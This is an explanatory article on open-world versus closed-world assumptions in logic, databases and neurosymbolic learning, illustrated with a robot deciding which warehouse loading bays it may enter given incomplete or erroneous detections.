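# Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions in Learning with Logical Knowledge

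## Missing facts and the systems that must interpret them

The closed-world assumption treats a fact missing from a knowledge base as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. A knowledge base, such as an airline's timetable or a robot's record of where objects are, is a set of recorded facts together with rules or axioms about them. Neither of these examples contains every truth about its subject, so a program that draws conclusions from one needs a policy for missing facts.

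*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) compares the open-world and closed-world assumptions and explains why databases omit negative facts. Its example has four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. A complete record would need eight more entries, one for every pair in which the teacher does not teach the student. In most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so people record only the positive ones. This saves data entry, but a missing fact can then mean either that the fact is false or that nobody checked. The ambiguity gets worse when a neural network supplies the facts, because networks produce both false negatives and false positives.

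### Three loading bays

A warehouse has three loading bays, A, B and C, and a robot that may enter a bay if and only if no person is in it. A camera with a detection network detects a person in bay A and nobody in bay B. It never points at bay C. The knowledge base then contains the list of bays, the entry rule and a single fact from the camera, person(bay A).

A statement of this kind, which ascribes a property to a named thing or a relation to several named things, is called a ground atom. artint.info's *5.1 Propositions*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, defines a model of a knowledge base as an assignment of true or false to every atom that makes everything in the knowledge base true. A model is therefore one complete way the world could be, consistent with the knowledge base. The three person atoms allow eight assignments. The recorded fact about bay A rules out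 half of them, leaving four models: B and C both empty, only B occupied, only C occupied, and both occupied. In each model, the rule determines which bays the robot may enter.

A knowledge base entails a statement when the statement is true in every model of the knowledge base. Here it entails person(bay A), and therefore that the robot may not enter bay A. The atom person(bay B) is true in two models and false in the other two, so the knowledge base entails neither it nor its negation. The same is true of person(bay C). A designer may have the real warehouse in mind, but the software has only the recorded sentences, and according to artint.info, any of the remaining models might describe the real warehouse.

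The knowledge base therefore holds no person fact for bay B or bay C, although the camera covered B and not C. It would contain the same sentences if the camera had covered C and not B. An engineer could add an atom such as scanned(bay B), but it would have no bearing on person(bay B) without a rule connecting them, and that rule would have to state how far to trust a scan that detects no one.

Under the closed-world assumption, both bays are empty because the knowledge base does not imply that anyone is in either one. Under the open-world assumption, their occupancy is unknown because the knowledge base also does not imply that either bay is empty.

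| | Bay A | Bay B | Bay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera did | detected a person | covered the bay, detected nobody | never covered the bay |
| Person fact in the knowledge base | person(bay A) | none | none |
| Closed-world reading | occupied, no entry | empty, robot may enter | empty, robot may enter |
| Open-world reading | occupied, no entry | unknown, no permission follows | unknown, no permission follows |

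Failing to derive permission to drive is weaker than deriving a command to stop. Someone still has to decide what the robot does when the knowledge base yields no answer, and a designer who lets it drive on by default reintroduces the closed-world assumption in the controller.

The closed-world reading is sensible where people have agreed on what a missing fact means. artint.info's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of an electrical system whose users list only the switches that are up, so an unlisted switch is one that is down, not one whose position is unknown. No such agreement covers the loading bays. The lack of a fact about bay B at least results from a scan, whereas the lack of one about bay C has no connection with the bay's state.

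Each reading also has a typical failure, which *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an entry on Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. Asked whether Curie was Australian, a closed-world system correctly answers "no", while an open-world system can only answer "unknown". But the entry lacks her Russian and French citizenships, so the closed-world system would wrongly answer "no" if asked whether she was French.

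### Facts with scores

A perception network is a neural network that turns images, text or sensor data into scored ground atoms. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits*, use one that maps an image to a probability for each atom. They combine it with an ontology (a set of axioms about classes and relations) and compute the probability that facts drawn with those probabilities satisfy the axioms. Systems that join a network to rules or an ontology in this way are called neurosymbolic.

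In the warehouse, a perception network might score person(bay A) at 0.94 and person(bay B) at 0.08. It has no image of bay C, so it computes no score for it. The entry rule works with true and false, not scores. The simplest interface records every atom that scores above a threshold, say 0.5, and discards the rest. The record then contains no atom for bay B, which scored low, or for bay C, which was never scored, and nothing in it distinguishes the two cases.

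Conclusions that depend on an absence, like those about an empty bay, are also common outside warehouses. In one experiment by Mashkova and colleagues, a network identifies toppings in pictures of pizzas, and the ontology defines a vegetarian pizza, in effect, as one without a meat topping. To recognise one, the system has to assume that the ontology names every possible topping, which its designers describe as a departure from open-world semantics.

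### Never observed, missed, or falsely reported

Suppose a person is standing in bay C while the camera points elsewhere. Their presence is a true fact that nobody observed. Someone has to turn the camera, because even a better detector would have no image to work on. Knowledge bases built from text have the same problem. Razniewski and colleagues list several causes: the sources are incomplete, some documents exist only on paper or on web pages that nothing links to, and curators run out of time.

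If the person is instead crouching behind a pallet in bay B, the camera covers the spot but the detector misses a true fact. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, call this a silent failure, meaning that the detector returns an empty result without warning although people are present. They tested a widely used detector, YOLOv8, on COCO, a standard collection of annotated everyday photographs, and it found 64.3% of the people. A second network that rejected images on which the detector was likely to fail raised the figure to 84.5% among the images it let through. With the same safeguard, the figure averaged only 34.2% on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unusual material. Systems that extract facts from text also miss true ones. The best systems in the 2023 survey by Razniewski and colleagues recovered 75% of the facts in a popular benchmark.

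*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) examines how errors in tracking pedestrians affect a robot's decision to stop or proceed. The robot relied on position estimates from a camera and proceeded when it had no estimate for a person, which is effectively a closed-world assumption. With the best localisation method tested and a safety distance of half a metre, the robot failed to stop in 56.7% of the unsafe samples in one scene and 77.5% in another. Missing estimates accounted for 33.0 and 64.2 percentage points of those figures, and wrong positions accounted for the rest. The robots were simulated, the videos came from elevated street cameras, and the detector had not been tuned for such views, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a robot would fail in a warehouse. The more useful finding is that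 missing estimates caused most of the failures to stop in both scenes.

How much a blank scan should count as evidence that nobody is there depends on how often the detector misses a person who is present, and detectors do not usually supply this number. *SAFARI* (2026) describes an inspection robot with this problem. When the robot has covered a spot and detected nothing, it treats that as negative evidence, weighted by distance and by the size of object it expects. The detector gives a confidence score for each positive detection but no estimate of its miss rate, and glare, transparency or poor contrast can hide an object that is near enough to detect.

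A blank scan of bay B is evidence that the bay is empty, though well short of proof. The strength of that evidence depends on the missing number, the detector's miss rate. Assume that one bay in ten is occupied and that the detector never raises a false alarm. If it misses 36% of people, roughly the COCO figure, a blank scan lowers the chance that bay B is occupied from 10% to (0.1 × 0.36) / (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9), or about 4%. If it misses 74%, as it did in the worse of the two street scenes, the chance falls only to about 7.6%. The chance that bay C is occupied stays at 10% in both cases.

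Unlike a missing fact, a false report adds something untrue to the knowledge base. The "person" in bay A may be a rucksack, for example. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) counts such errors on 4,400 forest images with nobody in them. The error rate varied widely between detectors. When the query named only people, between 63% and 79% of the false person detections overlapped somebody's belongings for three of the detectors, compared with about 6% for a fourth.

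A detector can also miss a target and report something else in its place. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested detectors on targets hidden behind other objects. In real video, 99% of the frames with an occluded target still produced a detection, and 94% of those detections were not on the target. In simulated clutter, one detector reported a hidden target present in about nine scenes out of ten because it had detected other objects of the same category. If two workers are in bay B and one of them is hidden, person(bay B) is true, but a recorded fact about where the hidden worker stands may well be false.

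Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption corrects a false report. Once person(bay A) is in the knowledge base, it is true in every model, so both kinds of system keep the robot out of bay A even though the bay is empty. As artint.info notes, if some axioms are false of the real world, the answers are not guaranteed to be true of it. An interface can also turn a missed detection into a false report. If the engineer records the blank scan of bay B as "no person in bay B", an open-world system will accept that as true and will not protect the worker crouching there.

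### Precision, recall and robustness

Precision is the share of asserted facts that are true. Recall is the share of true facts that the system asserts. Their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), is high only when both are high. Razniewski and colleagues define recall for a knowledge base by comparing it with an ideal one that contains every true statement about the domain. If Curie won 37 awards and her entry lists two of them, recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%. This works only if the ideal is well defined, as it is for birthplaces. For hobbies, it is unclear what a complete list would include.

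Suppose people are standing in bays A and C, but the record contains only person(bay A). The recorded person facts then have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. The same measures apply to conclusions. The closed-world system concludes that the robot may enter B and C. Only B is actually permissible, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. The open-world system grants no permissions, so it makes no false claims, but its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined because the denominator is zero.

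Robustness here means how little the conclusions worsen when facts are missing or the network misperceives them. Testing it requires a specific measure. Precision alone can mislead, because a system that always answers "unknown" never loses precision but is useless. A single error rate can also mislead. Taiwo and Ekechi found that perception errors slightly reduced the rate of unnecessary stops, because an undetected pedestrian cannot trigger one.

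### Three meanings of "open world"

So far, "open" has described facts about things the knowledge base names. The knowledge base lists bay C and its vocabulary includes the property of containing a person, so only the truth of person(bay C) is open.

The term can also describe individuals that the knowledge base does not name. Suppose the warehouse has a bay D that nobody entered into the system. Even with a certified "no person" for A, B and C, the statement "no bay contains a person" does not follow unless somebody adds that A, B and C are the only bays, which logicians call domain closure. Reiter's examples separate the two matters by leaving facts open while fixing a complete list of teachers or cities. Other authors conflate them. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) uses "closed world assumption" to mean that all objects are known in advance, and *Statistical relational learning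 and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) notes that people often call a model "open-world" when it leaves the domain of individuals undefined. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) uses the less confusing word "universe". Its method computes bounds on probabilities even when the set of objects is unknown beforehand or infinite.

In machine learning, the open-world and closed-world assumptions usually concern classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other. In open-set recognition, the classifier must identify the known classes correctly and reject everything else as unknown. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) also calls this setting the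 "open world assumption". *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) uses "closed-world assumption" for training in which all classes and data distributions are known and fixed.

These meanings are largely independent of one another, as the loading bays illustrate. If a forklift enters bay B, an open-set detector trained only on people and pallets would flag it as unfamiliar. The system cannot tell from that flag whether a person is in bay C, or learn that bay D exists. Conversely, a detector with two fixed classes can feed a knowledge base that treats every unrecorded fact about a person's presence as unknown.

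## Closed-world semantics, in which what cannot be derived is false

The standard formal definition of the closed-world assumption comes from the paper by Reiter, which circulated as a report in 1977 and appeared as a book chapter in 1978. Start with a knowledge base, KB, and find every ground atom that KB does not entail. Then add the negation of each of those atoms:

CWA(KB) = KB ∪ {¬a : a is a ground atom that KB does not entail}

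The symbol ¬ means "not". A closed-world system answers questions by ordinary deduction from this larger set.

In the warehouse example, we leave out the rule about which bays the robot may enter for now and use only the record of people. The closed-world assumption adds ¬person(bay B) and ¬person(bay C), which leaves only one of the four models, the one in which no one is in bay B or bay C.

An atom can follow from a knowledge base without appearing in it. In an inventory example from Reiter, the supply table lists Acme as a supplier of part p1 only. Under one rule, any supplier of a part also supplies its subparts, and p3 is a subpart of p1. A program that checked only the table would wrongly conclude that Acme does not supply p3. The system must therefore derive everything the rules allow before it treats the remaining atoms as false.

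*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) uses the same order in a test for language models. In one example, a rule permits deployment of a software service if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that the service passed its tests but doesn't mention approval, so under the closed-world assumption it has no approval and deployment is not permitted. Closure is the cautious choice here because the rule requires a recorded fact. In the warehouse, the rule for entering a bay requires the absence of a recorded fact, so closure lets the robot drive into bays that nobody has checked. Although the prompt stated the closed-world assumption, the accuracy of the six models tested ranged from 69% to 99.7% on closed-world questions.

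### Distinct names and a complete list of things

Two further assumptions usually accompany closure, and *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) defines both. The unique-name assumption is that different names denote different things. The domain-closure assumption rules out individuals missing from the database, such as bay D.

*Logic and Databases* (Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, 1984) describes a small staff database that records Jean and Paul as full professors, André as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor. When asked who is not a full professor, the system should answer "André and Pierre". To conclude this from the lack of entries listing them as full professors, it needs both domain closure, which restricts the candidates to these four people, and unique names, which rules out "Pierre" being another name for Jean.

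Stated as axioms for the warehouse, the assumptions are:

- **Closure of person:** if a person is in x, then x is bay A.
- **Unique names:** bay A ≠ bay B, bay A ≠ bay C, bay B ≠ bay C.
- **Domain closure:** everything is bay A, bay B or bay C.

Together with the fact person(bay A), these axioms have exactly one model, apart from trivial relabelling. Gallaire and colleagues explain why this holds for any ordinary database. Unique names and domain closure fix which things exist, so a second model could differ only in which facts are true. A model that lacked a recorded fact would contradict the record, and one with an extra fact would contradict the axioms that rule out unrecorded facts. No practical system stores all these axioms, since a database with 1,000 names would need 499,500 inequalities, one for each pair. Programs instead build the assumptions into how they answer queries.

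The unique-name assumption is risky when the names come from sensors. If two cameras assign separate track numbers to the same worker, a system that treats the numbers as different people will count that worker twice. Database theory partly addresses this problem with null values, which are placeholders for unidentified things. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* works through a case with two known suppliers, Acme and Foo, and a placeholder for whoever supplies part p3. The paper exempts the placeholder from the unique-name assumption with respect to suppliers, which results in three models: the unidentified supplier is Acme, Foo, or somebody else. An engineer could represent an unidentified worker in the same way.

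### When the record contains an "or"

Suppose a motion sensor in the passage to bays B and C detects that someone has entered one of them, but not which one. The knowledge base now contains "person(bay B) or person(bay C)". It entails neither atom, because B is empty in one model and C is empty in another. Reiter's definition therefore adds both negations. Together they contradict the disjunction, so the knowledge base no longer has a model. Because there is no model in which a statement could be false, it entails every statement, including one that permits entry to the occupied bay A.

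The same thing happens with general rules. Gallaire and colleagues use the rule that every cat is black or white and the fact that Felix is a cat. We can prove neither that Felix is black nor that he is white, so under the closed-world assumption both are false, which contradicts the rule.

The warehouse's entry rule causes this problem too. One direction of its "if and only if" is "if no person is in bay B, the robot may enter bay B", which is logically equivalent to "a person is in bay B or the robot may enter bay B". The camera's record entails neither alternative. Reiter's definition, applied to every ground atom at once, would make both false and so contradict the rule. The robot gets permission only if the system first closes the person facts and then applies the entry rule.

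Reiter states the theorem that a consistent Horn knowledge base remains consistent after closure. A Horn rule either has the form "if p and q, then r", with one positive conclusion and no negated conditions, or only forbids a combination, as in "not both p and q". The theorem holds because making true only the atoms that are true in every model of a consistent Horn knowledge base gives another model, which is the one that closure selects. This construction fails for the motion sensor's report. Neither bay B nor bay C is occupied in every model, so both come out empty, which makes the report false. A knowledge base need not be Horn to remain consistent after closure, however. If the camera also detects a person in bay B, the record entails person(bay B), closure makes only person(bay C) false, and the contradiction disappears.

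For knowledge bases that contain an "or", several repairs rely on minimal models. A model is minimal if its set of true atoms does not strictly contain that of another model. If one person is in bay A and another is in bay B or C, there are three models: A and B occupied, A and C occupied, or all three occupied. Only the first two are minimal. Jack Minker's generalised closed-world assumption, which Gallaire and colleagues describe, denies an atom only if it is false in every minimal model. The occupancy of B and of C therefore stays undecided, while an unrelated atom such as person(office) is still false. As a result, some questions no longer have a definite answer. Under the entry rule, "bay B occupied" and "entry to bay B permitted" each hold in some minimal model, so the system decides neither and the robot gets no permission.

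Circumscription, which John McCarthy introduced in 1980, minimises a chosen predicate. *Uncertainty and Incompleteness* (2013) gives the formula for circumscribing a predicate P in a set of statements F:

F(P) ∧ ∀P′ [(F(P′) ∧ ∀x (P′(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → P′(x))]

This means that P satisfies F, and no predicate that holds of fewer things also satisfies F. For propositional formulas, which have no variables, the remaining models are exactly the minimal ones, as *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Algorithm for Propositional Circumscription* (2010) explains. In his 1981 abstract, Reiter called closure by far the hardest of the three database assumptions to formalise and said that circumscription seemed to capture it correctly.

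But minimising can rule out too much. Given the motion sensor's report, circumscribing person implies that exactly one of B and C is occupied, although two people may have walked past the sensor. Reiter's later work on databases with incomplete information avoids this. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* illustrates the approach with a record that Foo supplies p1 or p3. The closure axiom lets a predicate hold only of things that appear in a recorded fact or a recorded "or" statement. The theory has three models, including one in which Foo supplies both parts. For the warehouse, this approach would allow people to be in both B and C while still ruling out anyone in the office.

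### Negation as failure and Clark's completion

Most rule-based programs infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails, rather than constructing Reiter's set of negations. Clark (1978) analysed this procedure in *Negation as Failure*. The inference needs justification because failing to prove something is not normally a reason to believe the opposite. Clark's justification is that the rules for a predicate implicitly define it, so they cover every case in which it is true. Clark's completion makes that definition explicit.

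Suppose the warehouse adds a badge reader to each bay. An engineer now writes two rules for person: a person is in a bay if the camera detects one there, or if a badge registers there. The entry rule becomes "the robot may enter x if x is a bay and not person(x)", where "not" means failure to prove. The completion takes four steps:

1. Rewrite each fact as a rule. The fact detected(bay A) becomes "detected(x) if x = bay A".
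2. Collect all the rules with the same conclusion and join their conditions with "or".
3. Replace "if" with "if and only if", and read each "not" as ordinary logical negation.
4. Make every predicate that has no facts or rules false of everything.

| Predicate | Facts and rules in the program | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| bay | bay(bay A), bay(bay B), bay(bay C) | bay(x) if and only if x is bay A, bay B or bay C |
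| detected | detected(bay A) | detected(x) if and only if x = bay A |
| badge | none | badge(x) is false for every x |
| person | person(x) if detected(x); person(x) if badge(x) | person(x) if and only if detected(x) or badge(x) |
| may_enter | may_enter(x) if bay(x) and not person(x) | may_enter(x) if and only if bay(x) and ¬person(x) |

Closure adds the "only if" half of each line. For person, this means that nobody is in a bay unless the camera or the badge reader has reported them, which is false whenever a worker without a badge crouches behind a pallet. Writing out the completion makes this assumption explicit, so an engineer can check it against the actual warehouse.

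To answer whether the robot may enter bay C, the program starts from the entry rule. It finds bay(bay C) among the facts, then starts a separate search for a proof of person(bay C). The camera rule requires detected(bay C) and the badge rule requires badge(bay C), but neither can be proved. The search fails, so "not person(bay C)" succeeds and the program permits entry. If a badge later registers in bay C, the same query fails. Logicians call this non-monotonicity, meaning that a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

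This formulation also removes the contradiction that the entry rule caused. The original "if and only if" gave neither side priority, whereas the program determines person before may_enter. The completed definitions have only one model, with a person in A and permission to enter B and C.

The inequalities from the previous assumptions are still needed. *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, from the artint.info textbook, gives the example of a class with three students, Huan, Manpreet and Karan. Under the completion, someone is a student if and only if they are one of those three. Concluding that Kim is not a student also requires inequalities stating that "Kim" is not another name for any of them.

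Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from the completion. The completion can be weaker than Reiter's definition, as artint.info illustrates with rules that refer back to themselves. The rule "p if p" completes to "p if and only if p", which is true whatever the value of p, so the completion does not determine p. A program searching for a proof of p never stops. Reiter's definition makes p false, because nothing entails it. The pair "a if not b" and "b if not a" completes to the statement that a and b have opposite values, without fixing which is true. The rule "a if not a" completes to a contradiction. None of this happens if the rules are acyclic, meaning that no atom depends on itself through any chain of rules. Each atom then has exactly one truth value. The stable-model semantics handles cyclic rules by accepting a set of atoms only if the rules derive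 exactly that set when each "not" is evaluated against the set itself. Under this semantics, p is false, the a-and-b pair has two stable models, and "a if not a" has none.

The programming language Prolog uses negation as failure, and its probabilistic relative ProbLog builds on the same closed-world reading.

### What closure buys

With one intended model, a system can answer a query by checking a single state of the world. If a record leaves 20 independent atoms unsettled, an open-world system has to account for more than a million models. Closure reduces them to one, so every yes-or-no question about the named things has an answer.

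The system does not need to store or list the negative facts. Reiter proved that if closure leaves a knowledge base consistent, a program can answer closed-world queries by looking up positive atoms and combining the results. In the inventory example, suppose a user asks which companies supply a widget that is part of p1 but do not supply p3. The program finds the suppliers of such widgets, Acme and Foobar, and removes the suppliers of p3, which leaves Foobar. Closed-world and open-world systems give the same answers to the positive lookups. They differ at the subtraction, where the closed-world system concludes that Foobar does not supply p3 because it cannot prove that Foobar does.

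Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, illustrates the saving in storage with a few cubes and pyramids on a table. Five positive facts record which object supports which. Without the closed-world assumption, a system also needs eight specific negative facts and seven general negative rules, such as the rule that no pyramid supports a block. The gap grows quickly as the domain gets larger. An airline that flies 400 direct routes among 100 cities would have to record 9,500 routes that it does not fly.

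Negative rules are still useful when someone updates the record. If cube 2 supports cube 3, a new entry that cube 3 supports cube 2 must be an error, but the system can detect it only if it has kept the rule that two blocks cannot support each other. The warehouse could likewise keep a rule that no worker is in two bays at once. In a Horn knowledge base, this rule would never change a closed-world answer, but it could reveal that one of two conflicting detections was false, though not which one.

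Closure also lets us define things by what they lack. *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of an empty course, one with no students enrolled. Without closure, a list of enrolments cannot establish that a course is empty, because there is always a model in which some unrecorded student has enrolled.

### A flight timetable and a medical history

A flight schedule is the standard case in which closure is right. If a schedule contains no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveller can conclude that there is none, and Reiter points out that people design schedules for this use. The airline decides which flights to run and publishes the list itself, so the list is unlikely to omit one. But if the compiler of the schedule does not know whether Air Canada connects Vancouver and Chicago, closure is not justified, because omitting the route amounts to claiming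 that the airline does not fly it.

A patient's allergies don't depend on what the medical record lists. An empty allergy list may mean that a doctor asked and the patient reported none, or that no doctor ever asked. Under the closed-world assumption, both cases imply "not allergic to penicillin", so a doctor may give penicillin to an allergic patient who was never asked.

Health-data standards therefore distinguish the two cases. Version 1.1 of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, a specification for exchanging patient records, has one code for "no information about allergies" and another for "no known allergies". HL7's later guidance recommends recording a known absence with an explicit entry, such as a code from the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for a health-record interface, specifies that an empty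 response means "not asked" and that "no known allergies" needs its own code. Even with that code, a patient may have an allergy that nobody has discovered. HL7 also provides separate codes for no known medication, food and environmental allergies, so a doctor who has asked only about food can record no known food allergies without ruling out an allergy to penicillin.

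## Open-world semantics, in which what is not settled stays unknown

Under the open-world assumption, an empty allergy list leaves open whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, because some models of the patient's record include the allergy and others do not. A knowledge base entails a statement that is true in all its models and refutes one that is false in all of them. If a statement is true in some models and false in others, its status is unknown.

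A program can find a statement's status with two searches, without listing the models, because a knowledge base entails a statement exactly when adding the statement's negation leaves no model. For person(bay C), the program first adds ¬person(bay C) to the camera's record and looks for a model, then adds person(bay C) instead and looks again. Both searches succeed, so the occupancy of bay C is unknown. For person(bay A), the first search fails because the record already contains person(bay A), so the answer is "yes".

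### Certain answers

Many queries ask for a list of things. Let Q(M) be the set of things that satisfy the query Q in the model M. The certain answers are the things that belong to this set in every model:

certain(Q, KB) = ⋂ {Q(M) : M is a model of KB}

The symbol ⋂ stands for the intersection, the elements that all the sets share. With the entry rule included, the camera's record has four models:

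| Model | Occupied bays | Bays the robot may enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C |
| 2 | A, B | C |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | A, B, C | none |

Bay A is occupied in all four models, so it is the only certain answer to "which bays are occupied?" No bay appears in every row of the last column, so "which bays may the robot enter?" has no certain answers.

Suppose a guard walks through bay B and finds it empty, and an engineer adds ¬person(bay B). This rules out models 2 and 4. The robot may enter B and C in model 1 but only B in model 3, so bay B becomes a certain answer and bay C stays unknown. The permission to enter bay B depends on a recorded negative fact, a kind of fact that Reiter's databases omit to save space.

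The formula also works for closed-world databases, with a smaller set of possible worlds. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, compares the two versions for tables with nulls, which are placeholders for unknown values. Only the values of the nulls vary in the closed-world version, while the open-world version also allows extra rows. In one of Libkin's examples, table R contains the row (1, 2), and table S contains the rows (null, 1) and (2, another null). Neither row of S can be (1, 2), whatever the nulls stand for, so (1, 2) is a certain answer to "which rows of R are missing from S?" in the closed-world version. It isn't a certain answer in the open-world version, because (1, 2) could be one of the extra rows in S.

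This is a general limit on tables that hold only positive facts. Libkin's open-world procedure for answering queries never marks a plain atom or a "there is a ..." statement as certainly false, and it never marks an "all" statement as certainly true.

### Description logic and OWL

An ontology can supply the negative and general statements that a plain table lacks. Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies, and are essentially fragments of first-order logic. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) sets out the syntax and semantics of one of them. An interpretation takes a non-empty set of things and assigns one of them to each name, a subset of them to each class, and a set of pairs of them to each role, which is a relation between two things. A model is an interpretation that satisfies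 every axiom and every recorded fact.

A small warehouse ontology might contain these axioms:

| Kind | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Driver ⊑ Worker | Every driver is a worker |
| Disjointness | Worker ⊑ ¬Robot | No worker is a robot |
| Domain | ∃supervisedBy.⊤ ⊑ Bay | Anything that has a supervisor is a bay |
| Range | ⊤ ⊑ ∀supervisedBy.Worker | Any supervisor is a worker |
| "Some" | Bay ⊑ ∃supervisedBy.Worker | Every bay has at least one worker as supervisor |
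| "Only" | HarmlessBay ≡ Bay ⊓ ∀stores.Harmless | A harmless bay is a bay that stores only harmless goods |

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", ≡ means "is the same class as", ⊓ means "and", and ⊤ is the class of everything. The class ∃supervisedBy.Worker contains the things with at least one supervisor who is a worker. The class ∀stores.Harmless contains the things that store nothing except harmless goods, including things that store nothing at all.

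These languages leave out much of first-order logic so that reasoning always finishes. Libkin notes that finding certain answers to arbitrary first-order queries is undecidable under the open-world assumption, so no program can solve every case. A program can always decide whether an ontology in the basic description logic ALC is consistent, but the running time can grow exponentially with the ontology's size if it contains general subclass axioms like those in the table. SROIQ, the logic behind the web standard OWL, is also decidable, but harder in the worst case.

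OWL adopts the open reading because its designers built it for the web, where people publish statements about the same things in separate documents. A document about a warehouse cannot list everything that other documents state about it. Loading another document should add conclusions without removing earlier ones, a property called monotonicity. The open reading also needs only ordinary first-order entailment, which already ranges over all models, whereas a closed reading needs an added closure mechanism.

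For similar reasons, OWL does not make the unique-name assumption, since two websites may use different names for one person. Instead, an ontology can state explicitly that two names refer to the same individual or to different ones. Suppose the ontology allows each bay at most one supervisor and the record lists both Ana and Ben for bay A. An OWL reasoner, a program that derives what an ontology entails, concludes that Ana and Ben are the same person. It detects an error only if the record also states that they are different people. Lazzari and colleagues, by contrast, do assume unique names.

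Domain and range axioms cause similar surprises, because many programmers expect them to check data, but they produce new conclusions. Lazzari and colleagues describe a network that extracts artistic influences from biographies and might wrongly output that Dischord Records, a record label, influenced the band The Smiths. Their ontology includes an axiom that only artists influence anyone. By itself, that axiom would imply that Dischord Records is an artist. A contradiction appears only because the ontology also includes an axiom that no artist is a label, and the data lists Dischord Records as a label. An engineer who wants to use an ontology to catch false detections therefore has to write the disjointness axioms as well.

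### An unnamed supervisor and a list of harmless goods

Suppose the record contains no supervisor for bay C. A database with a required supervisor column rejects the entry as incomplete. An OWL reasoner instead treats "every bay has a supervisor" as a fact about the warehouse and infers that somebody supervises C, so the missing entry is not an error.

Bay C has a supervisor in every model, but the supervisor is Ana in one, Ben in another, and someone the record does not name in a third. The answer to "Does bay C have a supervisor?" is therefore "yes", while "Who supervises bay C?" has no certain answers.

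Further reasoning can still use the unnamed supervisor. *Scalable Query Answering under Uncertainty to Neuroscientific Ontological Knowledge* (Zanitti, Soto and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuroLang, a language for querying data about the brain. Its rules can have conclusions of the form "there is a ...", with nulls standing for the unknown values. In the warehouse example, a rule might be that a bay passes its fire inspection if it has an extinguisher and a supervisor. Bay C then passes if it has an extinguisher, even though nobody knows who its supervisor is. Two nulls may stand for the same value, so one person could supervise both B and C.

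The usual definition of certain answers handles nulls poorly. Suppose the supervisor table contains the rows (bay A, Ana) and (bay C, null), and a query asks for each bay with its supervisor. The null can stand for a different person in each model, so the intersection omits bay C. Libkin proposes "certain answers with nulls", which keep such a row because the table contains it whatever value the null takes. In a separate paper, *How to Define Certain Answers*, Libkin argues more broadly that the intersection can give counterintuitive or plainly wrong results. Amendola and Libkin later gave the usual definition some support in *Explainable Certain Answers* (2018). They required an answer to come with an explanation of why it is more informative than other candidates, and for open-world and closed-world relational databases this requirement led back to the intersection.

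"Only" statements are hard for the opposite reason. Suppose the record lists two crates in bay B, both harmless. An open-world reasoner cannot conclude that all the goods in bay B are harmless, because in some models the bay also holds a third crate, full of solvent. Listing more harmless crates does not help, and the conclusion follows only if we add that bay B holds nothing except the listed crates. The vegetarian pizzas in the first section needed a similar addition, since "no meat topping" is an "only" statement about toppings.

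Suppose an engineer writes "bay B stores only harmless goods" as a safety rule, and a forklift then brings in crate 7, whose contents nobody has recorded. The reasoner reports no error. It infers that crate 7 is harmless, because the axiom applies to everything in bay B, even if the crate holds the solvents that the rule was meant to keep out. To produce a contradiction, the knowledge base would also need the fact that crate 7 is hazardous and an axiom that nothing is both hazardous and harmless.

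### Why "unknown" is not a third truth value

The statement "a person is in bay C" is either true or false in each model of the knowledge base. "Unknown" describes the set of models, and means that the statement is true in some and false in others. This distinction matters when a query combines statements. For example, "a person is in bay C or no person is in bay C" is true in every model, so the knowledge base entails it even though it entails neither half.

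A system that treats "unknown" as a truth value does not always make "p or not p" true. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic uses 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the third value. The value of "not p" is 1 minus the value of p, "p and q" takes the smaller of the two values, and "p or q" takes the larger. If person(bay C) has the value ½, so does its negation, and so does "person(bay C) or not person(bay C)". Every formula has the value ½ when all its atoms do, so Kleene's logic has no tautologies (statements that are true whatever the facts). Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. Unknown*, give the example of a man called George. We may not know whether George is single, but he is certainly single or not single.

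A different truth table would not solve the problem, because a truth table uses only the status of each half of a statement. The statement "a person is in bay B or a person is in bay C" also joins two unknown halves, but it is false in model 1 and true in the other three, so it is unknown. The input is "unknown, unknown" for both statements, but the correct outputs differ.

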